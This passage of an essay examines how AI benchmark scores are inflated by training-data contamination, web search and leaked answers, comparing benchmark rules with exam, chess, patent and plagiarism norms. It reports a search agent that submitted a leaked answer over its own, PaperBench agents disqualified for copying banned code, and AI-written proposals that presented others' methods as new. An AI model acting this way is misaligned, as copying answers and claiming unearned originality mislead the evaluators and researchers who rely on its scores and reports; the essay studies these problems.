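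This design is better than the familiarity test because it does not depend on guessing what the model remembers, but it has limited statistical power. AtCoder holds 10 to 18 of these contests a year, so each model had few contests after its cutoff, and a modest drop would be hard to see in a scatter plot. The comparison also detects only exposure to a particular contest, since general knowledge of such problems would raise scores both before and after the cutoff.

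Imajuku and colleagues measured the effect of some general knowledge separately by adding expert advice on standard optimisation techniques to an agent's instructions. The agent's average score rose from 1,121 to 1,448 on short contests and fell from 1,213 to 1,079 on long ones, on a scale where the average human scores about 1,260. The test used only ten problems, so the fall may be noise. Short contests often suit the standard techniques that the advice covered.

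### Texts that mean the same thing

All these checks look for traces of a particular document or contest. A model may instead have read something that poses the same problem in different words. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training text a semantic duplicate of a test question if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second. In one of their examples, the test question asks for a program to flatten a nested list (a list that contains other lists), and the training data contains a different program that does the same job.

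Researchers searched about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's data, comprising a 1% sample of the initial training text and all of the later training material. For each test question, they retrieved the most similar texts and had another language model judge whether they duplicated the question's meaning. They found at least one duplicate for every question in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Developers' filters for removing test questions mostly search for matching strings of text, and none of those the researchers tried would have removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

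It is hardly surprising that a large collection of code contains programs for flattening lists, and any professional programmer will have seen one too. Whether this inflates scores is a separate question, which Spiesberger and colleagues tested by giving Olmo 3 extra training on duplicates of half of a benchmark and then testing it on both halves. On MuSR, which consists of mystery stories that require careful reasoning, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. On MBPP, the form of the duplicates mattered:

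| Extra training on MBPP | Gain on questions with a duplicate in training | Gain on the other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 17 points | 2 points |
| Same problem in different form | 9 points | 7 points |

Exact copies mostly helped with the copied questions, while rewritten versions helped less with those but more with questions the model had not seen. This fits the result with the invented biographies, where varied wording made knowledge usable. It also means that a filter that removes only exact copies may leave in the texts that help a model more on the rest of the benchmark.

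Extra training on texts that were similar to the test questions but didn't pose the same problem produced no gain. Palavalli and colleagues had found that training on material of the same type as a test can help about as much as training on the test itself. The two results are compatible if "the same type" means problems made to the same pattern, not just texts on the same topic.

Spiesberger and colleagues think the higher scores mostly reflect contamination, meaning that they came without a matching improvement on new tasks, because the gains generally did not carry over to related benchmarks. This evidence is thin for MuSR. The related benchmark was TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, on which Olmo 3 scored 28% when guessing would give about 24%. A model scoring so close to chance might not show an improvement even if it had become somewhat better at mysteries.

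They also estimated the effect at a realistic level of exposure, about four duplicates of each test question per 10,000 training examples. Scores on unseen MuSR questions were 10 to 11 points higher than after training on clean data. But they took that rate from simple programming exercises, and their search had found no natural duplicates of MuSR questions. The experiment shows that a few duplicates per question can raise a score considerably, but not how often this happens with harder material.

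A model could learn a research paper's method poorly or thoroughly, depending on how often other texts restate it. Few texts will restate an obscure paper's method, but a well-known method soon appears in lecture notes, blog posts, follow-up papers and other people's code, each of which restates it in a new form. A model could learn a target paper's method thoroughly from such sources even if a developer had removed every copy of the paper from the training data.

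### Handing the method to the model

The most direct way to measure the effect of exposure is to give a model the method and see how much its score improves. The NanoGPT speedrun makes this possible. It is an online competition in which volunteers train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as they can on eight high-end chips. METR (2026) counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the time from 45 to 1.43 minutes. Each record comes with its code and a description of what changed.

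Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned 19 of the early records into tasks. The agent receives the code of one record and has to match the speed of the next. It may also receive up to three kinds of hint about the improvement: pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-English), a description in prose, or a short imitation research paper. The score is the fraction of the speedup that the agent recovers:

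fraction recovered = (t − t_agent) / (t − t_next)

Here t is the training time of the starting record, t_next is the training time of the next record, and t_agent is the agent's training time. If the starting record took 10 minutes and the next took 8, an agent that reaches 9 minutes has recovered half of the speedup.

Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the improvement on average. OpenAI's o3-mini recovered about 40% with pseudocode and 46% at best with all three hints. So a clear, convenient description of the published method roughly doubled the score or better, but more than half of the improvement was still not recovered. For DeepSeek-R1, a single hint was often worse than none. Zhao and colleagues suspect that it attempted complicated changes and produced code that did not run, whereas without a hint it tended to leave the code alone.

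One record relied on FlexAttention, a software tool released in August 2024, possibly too late for the models to have learned about it in training. Zhao and colleagues gave the models its documentation, including examples, to test whether missing knowledge was the problem. The fraction recovered fell from 10% to 6% for o3-mini and from 9% to 7% for R1. Reading about the tool just before using it did not make up for unfamiliarity with it, at least in these models.

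Models have improved a lot since then. In February 2026, the AI system *Aster* (2026) took the speedrun record from 96.8 seconds to 95.2, mainly by making better use of the chips' memory. It was the third AI system to contribute a record. METR (2026) later estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour, which would make Aster's contribution worth around $4,000. In May, the AI company Prime Intellect let two coding agents work for two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. According to the company's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), both beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps, and the better one reached 2,930.

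By August, people had brought the record down to 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a larger experiment that month, with 153 runs across 18 models, this time without internet access. The agents started from 3,290 steps and knew only that a better result existed. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps after almost nine days, closing 82% of the gap to the human record. GPT-5.5, one of the models behind the May agents, closed 8%.

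None of these runs repeats the test with hints, so they don't show how much a description of the method would help a current model. But the models got most of the way to a strong human result without being able to look anything up. Their training data very likely helped, since every ingredient of the winning solutions resembled something already in the literature. The models also have different knowledge cutoffs, so some may have trained on papers that others had not.

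But prior reading seems to explain little of the difference between the models. Prime Intellect reports that almost all of them found the same winning ideas. The better models repeated borderline experiments, retried ideas that had failed under an earlier setup, and removed changes that had stopped helping. Weaker models would drop an idea after one bad run, even though the cause was sometimes a bug in their own code. The exact ranking is uncertain because most models had at least three attempts and only the most promising attempts were continued, but the gap between 82% and 8% is much larger than the variation between attempts by the same model.

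Prime Intellect also tried a few runs in which the agents could search for papers. These agents came up with slightly less creative ideas than the ones that had to rely on what they retained from training.

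## What examination rules allow

An experiment can show how much an exposure raises a score, but not whether the exposure is fair. Examiners have long had to decide that for people. Their rules cover what a candidate may bring into the room, whom she may ask for help and, in one situation, what she may already know.

### Closed books, open books and exams at home

In a closed-book exam, candidates can use only what they remember. The format suits knowledge that people need at once, such as the right dose of a drug in an emergency. In an open-book exam, they may also consult texts, and the examiner usually cares more about whether they can find and apply the right passage. A take-home exam lasts hours or days and normally allows any published source, so it is the closest of the three to ordinary research. However, the examiner cannot see who does the work.

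PaperBench resembles a take-home exam because its agents may browse the web while they work. NatureBench is closer to a closed-book exam because it turns web search off.

Allowing books does not change what an exam measures unless the examiner also changes the questions. In *Comparing open-book and closed-book exams in international literature in English assessments*, Walland (2025) studied an exam for students of about 16 that has open-book and closed-book versions. Both versions use the same essay questions and marking criteria, but open-book students have a clean copy of the play. Walland made 17 comparisons between the versions by region and question, allowing for earlier attainment, age, gender and school. Most differences were small and not statistically significant. Open-book students scored about two marks higher out of 25 on three Shakespeare questions in India, and closed-book students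 scored about two marks higher on one question in Thailand.

*Comparing open-book and closed-book examinations* (Durning, Dong and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 37 studies. The 30 that looked at performance favoured closed-book exams, particularly where students had prepared more for them. Students also seemed to take longer over open-book exams. The review found no case for using either format exclusively.

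Students may do worse on an open-book exam because they study less when they expect to have the book. This drawback doesn't carry over to AI systems, because a model cannot choose to prepare less when it will have web access.

*Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains* reports that students at one medical school did better in an open-book exam than in a closed-book one, and that they improved more on recall questions than on questions about understanding or application. The odds of a correct answer were 1.13 times as high on recall questions as on the others in the closed-book exam, and 1.45 times as high in the open-book exam.

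The American Board of Internal Medicine, which certifies specialist doctors, studied the effect of allowing an online reference during its secure exams, with more than 800 doctors taking part (ABIM, 2017). The exam still separated stronger doctors from weaker ones, as Kuehn (2017) reported for the news site Medscape, and the stronger doctors gained more from the reference. If research works the same way, giving everyone the same library will not make their scores converge, and part of the gain a good researcher or model gets from it will reflect skill. A tester who discounted the whole gain would therefore discount some of that skill too.

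Closed-book exams also have a teaching purpose. Rummer, Schweppe and Schwede (2019), in *Open-Book Versus Closed-Book Tests in University Classes*, gave psychology students two or three questions in each of seven lessons and let half the students use their notes. Those who had worked without notes did better on a surprise test in the eighth week and again on the final exam six weeks later. Durning and colleagues had found little such difference, and a later review, *Does the Format of an Assessment Affect Learning?* (2023), describes mixed results overall but slower forgetting after closed-book tests. Any such benefit is a reason to give closed-book exams to students, who will need the knowledge next year, but not to models, because taking a benchmark does not change their weights.

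### Someone else's answer

Open-book rules generally allow published material but restrict help from other people. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) now offers doctors an online assessment of 600 questions over five years. They may use any printed or electronic resource they would use in daily practice, but may not seek or receive help from anyone in answering. So a doctor may read a colleague's article about a rare disease, but may not phone the colleague about question 12. Even if the colleague knows no more than she put in the article, reading it is different from phoning her, because the article wasn't written to answer question 12 and the doctor still has to work out that it applies.

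Some published material is neither clearly allowed nor clearly forbidden. The literature students in Walland's study may bring a clean text, but many editions include a publisher's notes and summaries. "It's impossible to buy a Shakespeare text that doesn't have some notes," complained one assessor, who was uneasy about students with notes competing against students without them. Another assessor doubted that the notes would help anyone reach the higher marks. The problem is greater with a winner's write-up of a Kaggle competition, because it is publicly available and covers the exact task being attempted.

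AI tools can be both a reference and a helper. ABIM's *To Share or Not to Share* (2025) warns doctors against typing a whole question into an AI tool, and ABIM monitors for questions that turn up in such tools. ABIM says it is concerned that questions will leak, but the effect is still stricter than PaperBench's rules, which let human baseliners give ChatGPT any part of the task.

### Questions seen in advance

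Testing specialists call it item preknowledge when a candidate has seen the actual questions or answers of a live exam before sitting it. The ban applies to what candidates remember, so someone who memorises leaked questions at home breaks the rules even if they bring nothing into the exam room.

ABIM's best-known case concerned Arora Board Review, a New Jersey company that prepared doctors for certification exams. The company encouraged customers to send in questions they remembered right after taking the exam, and passed on questions that earlier customers had recalled. Every candidate had signed a pledge not to disclose or reproduce exam content. In June 2010, ABIM sanctioned 139 doctors for sharing or soliciting questions and took legal action against five of the worst offenders (ABIM, 2010). It suspended certifications for up to five years, barred uncertified offenders from its exams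 for at least a year and withdrew hundreds of questions. A settlement with ABIM the same month permanently banned the company and its owner from collecting or selling exam content.

ABIM based its sanctions on what people had done. Doctors who had solicited or passed on questions had their certification suspended, and anyone who had organised the collection of questions faced losing it permanently. Others whom ABIM believed to have taken the course received a letter of concern for not reporting it. These sanctions make sense as discipline, but they leave open how to treat the exam scores of people who were exposed to the questions and did nothing wrong.

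ABIM's reasoning about scores is easier to apply to benchmarks. *To Share or Not to Share* objects to preknowledge of exam questions partly because it is unfair to candidates who lack it, and partly because it casts doubt on the candidate's own knowledge. The second objection applies even if the candidate came across the questions by accident, because a score that reflects memory of the questions is still poor evidence of medical knowledge.

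Examiners can look for preknowledge by comparing a candidate's results on questions that may have leaked with results on new questions of similar difficulty. Someone who gets 90% of the old questions right and 60% of the new ones may have seen the old ones beforehand. Dekoninck and colleagues' test for contamination in models follows the same logic. Examiners can also look for difficult questions answered too quickly to have been read properly, and for groups who share the same mistakes. If two people both miss a question with five options, and the four wrong options are equally tempting, they will choose the same one a quarter of the time. Matching on nearly every mistake suggests a shared answer sheet with errors in it.

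Such evidence can be enough to cancel a score. In early 2024 the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) programme announced that it had found anomalous results associated with Nepal. Such results can indicate earlier access to secret exam content. The programme invalidated those scores and required the examinees to take a validation exam. A judge refused an emergency request to restore the scores of 832 graduates, and MDedge's *Judge Won't Overturn Invalidated USMLE Scores* reports that he put public safety first. He dismissed the discrimination suit the following January. According to Bloomberg Law's *Nepali Test-Takers Fail in Bias Suit Against Medical Examiners* (2025), he held that the two doctors who sued had signed away their claims, and that the claims would have failed anyway.

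Neither ruling established that all 832 candidates had cheated, but the programme could doubt the scores without showing this. The validation exam lets an honest candidate recover, because real medical knowledge should carry over to questions that have not leaked.

Past papers are different because the exam board has retired the questions. Teachers hand them out freely, and a student who works through ten years of them has done nothing wrong. This practice raises scores modestly. James Kulik and colleagues combined 40 studies in 1984 and found that one practice test raised later scores by about 0.23 standard deviations when the questions were different and 0.42 when they were the same. Those gains would move an average candidate from the 50th percentile to the 59th and 66th, respectively. A 2007 analysis of 50 studies of cognitive ability tests, by John Hausknecht and colleagues, found an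 overall gain of 0.26 standard deviations from retaking a test, with larger gains when the questions were identical or people received coaching.

These studies mostly measured people who had taken a test before, which differs somewhat from studying past papers with the answers. Still, the results fit the distinction examiners draw. Practising on similar questions raises scores a little, and that gain may reflect real learning, such as how to pace oneself. Practising on the same questions raises scores more, and the extra gain is hard to attribute to learning the subject.

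### The benchmarks' rules

Starace and colleagues wrote something close to an open-book rule for PaperBench. It bars agents from using certain code and replications, which are other people's answers to the same question. Agents also never see the detailed marking scheme, so they have to infer from the paper what a grader will look for.

Enforcement is basic. The log search that caught 10 of the 646 runs would miss a copy of the code at an address nobody had listed.

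Giving those 10 runs a zero punishes cheating, as an examiner would, but it is a questionable way to measure how well a model replicates papers. On one paper, GPT-4o's three runs scored 0, 2.7% and 19.3%, and the zero was a disqualification. The average is 7.3% with that run and 11% without it. Repeating the run under closer supervision would be more informative. A zero makes more sense if the score should also reflect whether an agent follows the rules.

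MLE-bench is stricter. Chan and colleagues forbid agents to view other people's solutions to the competition. Their monitoring program also checks whether an agent called another language model to help it write code, much as a person might phone a colleague. They compare each agent's code with the 50 top notebooks for the competition using Dolos, a tool that teachers use to catch plagiarism. Dolos ignores the names of variables and functions, so renaming them doesn't hide copying. It then breaks each file into overlapping sequences of 23 code elements and counts how many two files share. Chan and colleagues disqualify and review any submission that is more than 60% similar to any notebook. No medal-winning submission reached that threshold.

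A 60% threshold leaves a lot of room. An agent could copy the decisive third of a winning notebook and write the rest itself.

One rule in MLE-bench restricts what agents may use from memory. Agents must produce their predictions with a separate model rather than write them from their own knowledge, because a language model could have memorised the test labels. The rule bans the crudest form of item preknowledge, but it is hard to enforce. The monitoring program flagged 14.1% of o1-preview's medal-winning submissions as written directly by the agent, and human reviewers judged all of those flags to be false.

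MLE-bench's ban on viewing solutions is stricter than the rule the human entrants faced. Kaggle forbids teams to share code privately, but during a live competition anyone may post a public notebook, and other entrants may build on it. A person could therefore win a bronze medal with an improved version of a public notebook, while an agent that did the same in MLE-bench would risk disqualification. The stricter rule is meant to account for the fact that the notebooks available today include some written after the competition ended, but it also means that agents are compared with people who worked under a looser rule.

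#### Agents that found the answer sheet

Banning a few sites is a weak defence once answers have spread. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) ran three Perplexity search agents on three sets of exam-style questions. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found copies with answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The rate was 3.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. In one logged case, an agent worked out its own answer, saw that it differed from the leaked one and submitted the leaked one.

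The questions with leaked answers might have been easier, so Han and colleagues ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Because so few questions were affected, this changes the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam by at most half a percentage point. They point out that a difference of a point or so can decide which model ranks first.

Much of the leak came from third parties who had copied restricted data sets and posted them openly. Some had even removed the marker string that lets developers keep test questions out of training data. The count is probably too low, since Han and colleagues looked only for Hugging Face addresses containing the benchmark's name. But agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved such pages.

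Search roughly tripled the score of the most thorough Perplexity agent on Humanity's Last Exam, and blocking Hugging Face, the source of the leak, removed only a small part of that gain. Limiting searches to pages from before the benchmark's release lowered the score further, but it stayed well above the score without search. This suggests that most of the gain came from ordinary published material, which an open-book exam would allow, although Perplexity's date filter is imperfect.

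These were short questions, where copying the answer completes the task. An agent that finds a research paper's code still has to get it to run, so the same leak might help less on PaperBench.

### A memory that cannot stay outside

Exam rules are written on the assumption that an invigilator can distinguish what a candidate remembers from what she has brought with her. Chess players ran into the trouble with this assumption long before language models. The laws of chess forbid a player to consult notes during a game, but chess programs have traditionally come with an opening book, a file of prepared moves drawn largely from games between strong human players. While a position is in the file, the program can play a move from it without calculating.

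Critics say that a chess program using a stored file of openings is reading from notes at the board. Defenders answer that a grandmaster has also memorised thousands of openings, and that the file is simply the program's memory. Both descriptions are accurate, and the laws of chess don't settle which should apply, because they were written for players whose memory and notes are easy to tell apart.

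The organisers of a 2006 match in Bonn between Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, and the program Deep Fritz settled on a compromise. Deep Fritz kept its opening book, but while it was playing from the book, Kramnik could see on its display which moves it was considering, how often people had played them and with what results. He received a copy of the program some weeks before the match to practise against, although the final version had an updated book. During the match, the programmers could make only limited changes to the book and none to the rest of the program.

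Another term concerned endgame tables, which list the perfect move for every position with only a few pieces left. With these tables, the program can look up the answer instead of judging the position. The organisers limited Deep Fritz to tables for five pieces, although tables for six were available. So they shared the program's knowledge of published games with its opponent and restricted the program's access to outright solutions.

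Deep Fritz won four points to two. Kramnik lost one game long after the opening by overlooking a checkmate on the next move, so the result is poor evidence of whether the compromise was fair.

Taking away a program's opening book can also be unfair. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, in a match where neither program had an opening book. But AlphaZero had learned by playing millions of games against itself, and nobody could remove what it had learned about openings from its weights. Commentators complained that Stockfish had been handicapped. DeepMind's fuller paper the following year included games against a version of Stockfish with a strong opening book, and AlphaZero won those too.

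Turning off web search for language models has the same flaw, because it puts a small model that relies on search at a greater disadvantage than a large one that has retained the literature. When prior knowledge is stored in a separate file, it is at least possible to play a match both with and without it. The same comparison for a language model would require retraining it without the papers in question.

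### Where benchmarks differ from exams

The rules for exams and for the two benchmarks line up against the four levels of exposure as follows.

| Exposure | Closed-book exam | Open-book exam | PaperBench | MLE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | From memory | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Related work or past papers | From memory | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Published method for this task | From memory | Usually allowed | Supplied | Banned if looked up |
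| The answer itself | Banned, even from memory | Banned, even from memory | Code banned if looked up; marking scheme hidden | Code banned if looked up; labels banned even from memory |

Examiners let candidates use nearly anything they remember except questions and answers from exams still in use. On that principle, a model or a person could use whatever they had learned about a published method, but a score that depended on remembered code or test labels would not count for either. The benchmarks have no rule about remembered code, and nobody has a reliable way to enforce one.

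The principle does not fully apply to research benchmarks. Exam boards keep live questions secret, so anyone who has seen them either broke a promise or benefited from someone who did. Research benchmarks mostly take their tasks from public work. A student who read a paper's code in 2024 did so before the benchmark existed, and a developer who trained a model on that code may not have known it would become an answer sheet. It would be wrong to call this cheating, but it raises the same doubt about what the score means as a leaked exam does.

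Examiners also need much stronger evidence to cancel a doctor's score than benchmark testers need to set aside a model's. Cancelling a score on weak evidence could end an innocent doctor's career, while setting aside a model's suspicious score wastes some computing time and perhaps causes some embarrassment.

An exam samples a few topics from a large syllabus, so a student who happens to have revised the right ones gets a better mark than she deserves. That luck tends to even out over many questions, but adding more tasks to a benchmark would not even out the advantage of a model that had already seen every target paper.

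The largest difference between certifying exams and research benchmarks is how people use the scores. A certifying exam establishes that a person meets a standard that everyone faces under equal conditions. A doctor who passes will mostly treat diseases whose treatment is already in the textbooks, so an exam on published knowledge tests what she will need at work. Forecasters use research benchmarks to estimate how AI systems will do on problems that nobody has solved, and equal conditions are not enough for that. If a model and a human baseliner both remembered the authors' code, the comparison between them might be fair, but both scores would still overestimate how well they would do on unsolved problems.

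## What patent law and scholarly credit say about using published work

Patent examiners and journal referees have to decide whether a piece of work adds anything to what was already public, which exam boards seldom have to do. Examiners and referees both expect people to build on published work, but they differ in how much they care what a person had read.

### Novelty and the public record

A patent lets an inventor stop other people from making, using or selling an invention, usually until 20 years after the application. In return, the inventor publishes how it works. To qualify for a US patent, an invention must be useful, new and non-obvious.

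Section 102 of the US patent statute requires an invention to be new. With a few exceptions, an inventor cannot patent an invention if anyone had already patented it, described it in print, sold it or otherwise made it public before the application date. Everything public by that date is prior art. To reject an application for lack of novelty, an examiner must find a single earlier disclosure that contains every element of the claimed invention, according to a US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) notice in the Federal Register (2024).

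A document can be prior art even if nobody has read it, as long as an interested person in the field could have found it with reasonable diligence. In 1986 a US appeals court accepted a single copy of a doctoral thesis in a German university library as prior art.

Under section 103, the invention must also differ from the prior art in a way that would not have been obvious to "a person having ordinary skill in the art". In judging obviousness, the examiner may combine several documents. This imaginary person knows all the relevant prior art but has only the ability of a typical worker in the field. No real engineer knows all the prior art, because nobody can read everything. A language model trained on most of a field's papers comes closer than any human, though it retains them unevenly.

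### What the inventor had read

In 1960 Fred Winslow applied for a patent on a machine that opened plastic bags for filling with a jet of air. Pins through holes in the bags' flaps held the stack in place. An earlier machine by Gerbe worked in much the same way but held the bags with a clamp. Another earlier machine, by Hellman, filled envelopes hung from a rod through their flaps.

In *Application of Fred P. Winslow* (1966), the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals pictured Winslow in his workshop with earlier patents by Gerbe and Hellman "hanging on the walls around him". The court reasoned that anyone who could see both would think of adding Hellman's rod to Gerbe's clamp, so it refused Winslow a patent. It presumed that he knew the prior art and did not ask whether he had ever seen it. One judge dissented, arguing that Winslow's pins looked obvious only in hindsight and had not occurred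 to Gerbe.

Courts no longer presume that the inventor knows the prior art. The Federal Circuit, which now hears US patent appeals, rejected that presumption in *Kimberly-Clark v. Johnson & Johnson* (1984). The trial judge had found that a company defrauded the patent office by failing to disclose earlier work, reasoning that applicants are presumed to know of such work. Judge Giles Rich, who wrote the appeals court's opinion, objected that this reasoning would make an inventor in Wisconsin guilty of fraud for not mentioning an untranslated Japanese patent he had never heard of. The presumption was also unnecessary, because the statute had since 1952 provided an imaginary person of ordinary skill, and courts could attribute complete knowledge of the prior art to that person instead.

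The change did not affect which inventions deserve patents. An examiner still compares the invention with the public record, so an inventor's private reading neither helps nor hurts. Suppose the student and a user of the model each apply to patent a training method that appeared in an obscure thesis ten years ago. Both applications fail, even though the student had never seen the thesis and the model had trained on it. If both had improved on the thesis in a non-obvious way, both could succeed, however closely they had studied it.

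Actual knowledge does matter for disclosure. Applicants must tell the patent office about any material prior art they know of, and in *Kimberly-Clark* the court limited this duty to what the inventor and his representatives actually knew. Reading a paper doesn't disqualify an inventor from building on it, but he may have to disclose it.

Patent law is a poor guide to measuring ability, though. Learned Hand, an influential American judge, wrote in 1950 that an inventor must accept the position of "a mythically omniscient worker in his chosen field". He recognised that this would deprive talented people of rewards they deserved. Courts accept this because a patent on something already public would take it away from everyone else. A benchmark has no such reason to ignore rediscovery. An engineer who reinvents a published method without help gets no patent, but she has shown the kind of ability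 that a research benchmark is meant to measure.

### Combining known parts

Most research combines things that other people have already published. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), a dispute about accelerator pedals, the Supreme Court considered when such a combination is too obvious to patent. Steven Engelgau had patented an adjustable pedal with an electronic sensor on a fixed pivot. In an earlier patent, Asano had described an adjustable pedal with a fixed pivot but no sensor. In another, Smith had recommended putting the sensor on a part that does not move, so that its wires would not wear out. Carmakers were switching to electronic throttles and needed pedals that worked with them.

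The Court held that a pedal designer of ordinary skill would have found it obvious to put a sensor on Asano's pivot. It reasoned that combining familiar elements by known methods is likely to be obvious when the results are predictable. The lower court had looked too narrowly for something in the earlier patents that would lead a designer to this combination. The Supreme Court replied that the imaginary designer is "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton". The test is whether the combination would have been obvious to that designer, not to Engelgau.

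The Court also warned that an invention is not obvious merely because all its parts were known, since almost every invention is made of known parts. It cited a battery that Adams had invented using magnesium and cuprous chloride electrodes with plain water. Earlier publications had warned against such electrodes, but the battery worked unexpectedly well, and the Court upheld the patent in 1966.

The same test can distinguish between two research results that both combine known parts. Nearly any Kaggle competitor would try averaging the predictions of five models, and the gain is fairly predictable. Few people would have predicted that two known changes that each make a model worse would improve it when combined.

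### Copyright and access

In copyright law, unlike patent law, it matters what a person had seen. Copyright protects the way someone has expressed something, such as the text of a paper or the code of a program, but not the ideas or methods in it. Only copying infringes copyright, and two people who independently write the same tune can each own the copyright in their version. Someone who sues for infringement therefore usually tries to prove that the defendant had access to the earlier work and that the two works are similar.

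A defendant can owe damages for copyright infringement even if they copied the earlier work without remembering it, which is called cryptomnesia. In 1976 a federal judge found that George Harrison had copied the Chiffons' "He's So Fine" in his song "My Sweet Lord". The judge accepted that Harrison had not done so deliberately, but concluded that he had copied it subconsciously, and that this was still infringement because he had access to the song, which had been hugely popular.

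Software companies sometimes use a "clean room" to copy the function of a rival's program. One team studies the program and describes what it does, and a second team that has never seen the code writes a new program from the description. Because access to the original matters in copyright law, the second team's ignorance of the code is good evidence against a copyright claim. It is generally no defence against a patent claim, because an inventor can infringe a patent without knowing that it exists.

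People who object that a model had read the target paper are reasoning much as a copyright lawyer would, while those who ask only whether the model's result improves on the published record are reasoning like a patent examiner. The copyright approach suits the claim that the agent worked something out by itself. That claim depends on what the agent had access to, so it is very hard to establish for a method that was on the web before the model's training data ended. The patent approach suits the claim that the agent found something new, which depends only on the public record and can be checked by anyone able to search it.

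### Ordinary skill when everyone has AI

In its April 2024 notice, the USPTO asked the public 15 questions about how AI affects prior art and ordinary skill. AI can produce vast numbers of technical descriptions that no human has reviewed, and the office asked whether these should count as prior art and block human inventors' patents. It also asked whether the "person" of ordinary skill must be human, and how examiners should decide which AI tools that person is presumed to use.

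An examiner usually has to judge obviousness as of the application date, but an AI tool may have trained on later material, a problem similar to the one with old Kaggle competitions. If an examiner in 2026 asked a current model whether an invention from 2019 was obvious, the answer could draw on seven years of hindsight.

The more skill the imaginary person has, the more inventions will seem obvious to her. If examiners assumed that she had a capable AI assistant, patents would be harder to get for every applicant, including those who had not used AI. Respondents to earlier consultations disagreed about whether this would be right. Some thought that an AI system's contribution to an invention should always count as obvious. Others thought that using AI should not make an invention any more likely to be obvious, and some pointed out that AI tools were not yet common in every field.

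The office held a public listening session and collected written comments, including the Intellectual Property Owners Association's *IPO Comments on Impact of AI on Prior Art and PHOSITA* (2024). ("PHOSITA" stands for "person having ordinary skill in the art.") The changes that followed mostly concerned other matters. In November 2025 the office withdrew its earlier guidance on who counts as the inventor when AI has helped. Under that guidance, examiners were to consider whether a person's prompts were a significant contribution. The USPTO's replacement, *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions*, treats AI systems as tools that human inventors use. IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda* (2026), which surveys the office's AI measures as of May, mentions no new guidance on prior art or ordinary skill.

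The office has also begun to use AI to search for prior art. Under a pilot that started in October 2025, applicants can receive a list of up to ten documents before an examiner looks at their application. One attorney told IPWatchdog that three of his ten were barely relevant and the other seven were not relevant at all. This is one person's experience, and few applicants had joined the pilot by April 2026. But a rule that compares work with the whole public record depends on someone finding the relevant part of it, which researchers who look for copied ideas have also found difficult.

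### Credit in scholarship

Scholars apply a similar rule about novelty and also require people to name their sources. In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that scientific findings belong to the whole community, and that a discoverer can claim only recognition for them. Anyone may use a published method without asking or paying, but they must cite its author and must not present the method as new.

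US government policy defines plagiarism as appropriating another person's ideas, processes, results or words without appropriate credit. Because the definition includes ideas, rewording someone else's method without crediting them is still plagiarism. The policy treats plagiarism as research misconduct only if it is intentional, knowing or reckless. A researcher who honestly rediscovers a published result has therefore done nothing wrong. Once she learns of the earlier paper, though, she should cite it and stop claiming to have been first.

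Researchers can usually use general knowledge of the field, the first level of exposure, without citing its source. For example, they don't cite Augustin-Louis Cauchy, who described gradient descent in 1847, every time they use it to train a neural network. They do need to cite a published method for the task at hand.

Scholars are more permissive than patent examiners about the fourth level, the answer itself. A researcher may run another team's code and build on it, as long as the licence allows this and she credits the source. An agent that did the same in PaperBench would score zero, even if it cited the code. This rule makes sense for a replication test, because running the original code does not show that an agent can rebuild the experiment, but it has little to do with honesty about sources.

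### Plagiarism in AI-written proposals

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, tested whether AI systems meet the scholarly standard. An earlier study by Chenglei Si and colleagues had found that experts judged research proposals written by a language model to be more novel than those written by people, but those experts were not looking for sources. Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 specialists in language processing to assume that each AI-written document was plagiarised and to look for the original.

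The experts examined 50 documents. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of them by running Si and colleagues' system, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 12 topics the experts knew well. The other 14 were showcase examples: four proposals from the earlier study and ten papers by a system called The AI Scientist. The experts scored each document from 1, for a completely original method, to 5, for a method that matched one or two earlier papers step by step. A score of 4 meant that much of the method combined two or three earlier works. Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism.

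They then asked the people who wrote the supposed source papers whether they agreed. These authors confirmed scores of 5 for seven documents and 4 for five others, together 24% of the total. The figure was 36% including cases where the authors could not be reached. Five of the 14 showcase examples were among the confirmed cases.

One proposal for measuring a model's uncertainty followed a 2023 paper throughout but renamed its parts. The paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" became a "resonance graph". The 2023 paper's authors agreed that the methods matched.

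Telling experts to presume guilt could have inflated the scores. In four cases the source authors lowered a score by at least two points. The confirmed figures account for this, but source authors have an interest in finding their own ideas in other people's work. But the experts also had limited time and probably missed some sources. With only 50 documents, the margin of error is wide, from about 14% to 37%.

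Gupta and Pruthi did not give the experts any human proposals to check in the same way, which is a bigger problem for comparing AI with people. Many doctoral students have proposed something that already existed. The study is good evidence that these systems often presented known methods as new, but it doesn't show that they did so more often than people do.

It also does not establish where the methods came from. The proposal system first searched for relevant papers and then asked the model for ideas based on them, so a copied method could have come from a paper the model had just read or from its training data. Scholars would expect a citation in either case.

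Software was much worse than the experts at finding the originals. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised the match 89% of the time when it was given a proposal and its source together, but only 51% of the time when it first had to find the source with an academic search engine. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 proposals they submitted.

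### An Erdős problem with an old answer

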